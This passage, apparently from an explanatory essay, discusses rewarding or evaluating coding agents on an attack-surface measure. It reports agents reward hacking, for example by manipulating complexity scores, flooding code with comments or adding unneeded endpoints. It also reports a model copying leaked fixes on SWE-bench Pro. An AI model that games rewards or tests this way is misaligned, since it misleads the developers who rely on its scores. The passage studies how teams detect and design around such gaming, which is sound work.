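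Language models can also look for hacking during training, but they miss a lot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) collected 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of reward hacking, including manipulating complexity scores and flooding code with comments. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% at detection when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Newer models may do better. Comparing runs suits GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each task, but it would help less if every attempt in a group used the same trick.

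### Reward or held-out evaluation

A team that uses an attack surface measure as a reward can change how its agent behaves, but can no longer rely on that measure to judge the result. If the team uses the measure only for evaluation, it remains an independent check, but agents will keep adding unneeded endpoints until someone acts on the scores.

A measure can lose some of its independence when it is used to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. The Copilot teams used a set of 19 test cases to choose between versions of their model, and the chosen versions passed 18 and 19 of them. According to the report, these scores partly reflect the selection and aren't independent evidence of quality. A team that picked the version with the lowest attack surface score would face the same problem, though less severely than if it had trained on that score for thousands of steps.

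Evaluations can also suffer from leaked answers. Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the share of tasks Opus solved fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's score fell by about 21 percentage points, to 54.0%. Without these precautions, an attack surface evaluation would partly measure how well the original developers limited attack surface, because the agent could copy their patches.

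A team could use one measure for training and another for evaluation. The reward might count new endpoints and unused permissions, while for evaluation the team attacks the running program and compares it with experts' maps of a few projects. The two measures should work differently, because two static tools might both miss a merged endpoint or a page that only appears in a settings file. If the training score improved and the held-out results did not, the team would know to stop training. The FALCON experiments should have been stopped for this reason, since the reward rose while held-out security fell.

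A team can also use the measure without training on it, by running an agent several times and keeping the passing patch with the least excess surface. The agent then can't learn to game the measure, although some patches may score better than they should by chance. Four attempts take about four times as much compute as one, and this method can't help when every attempt adds the same unneeded page.
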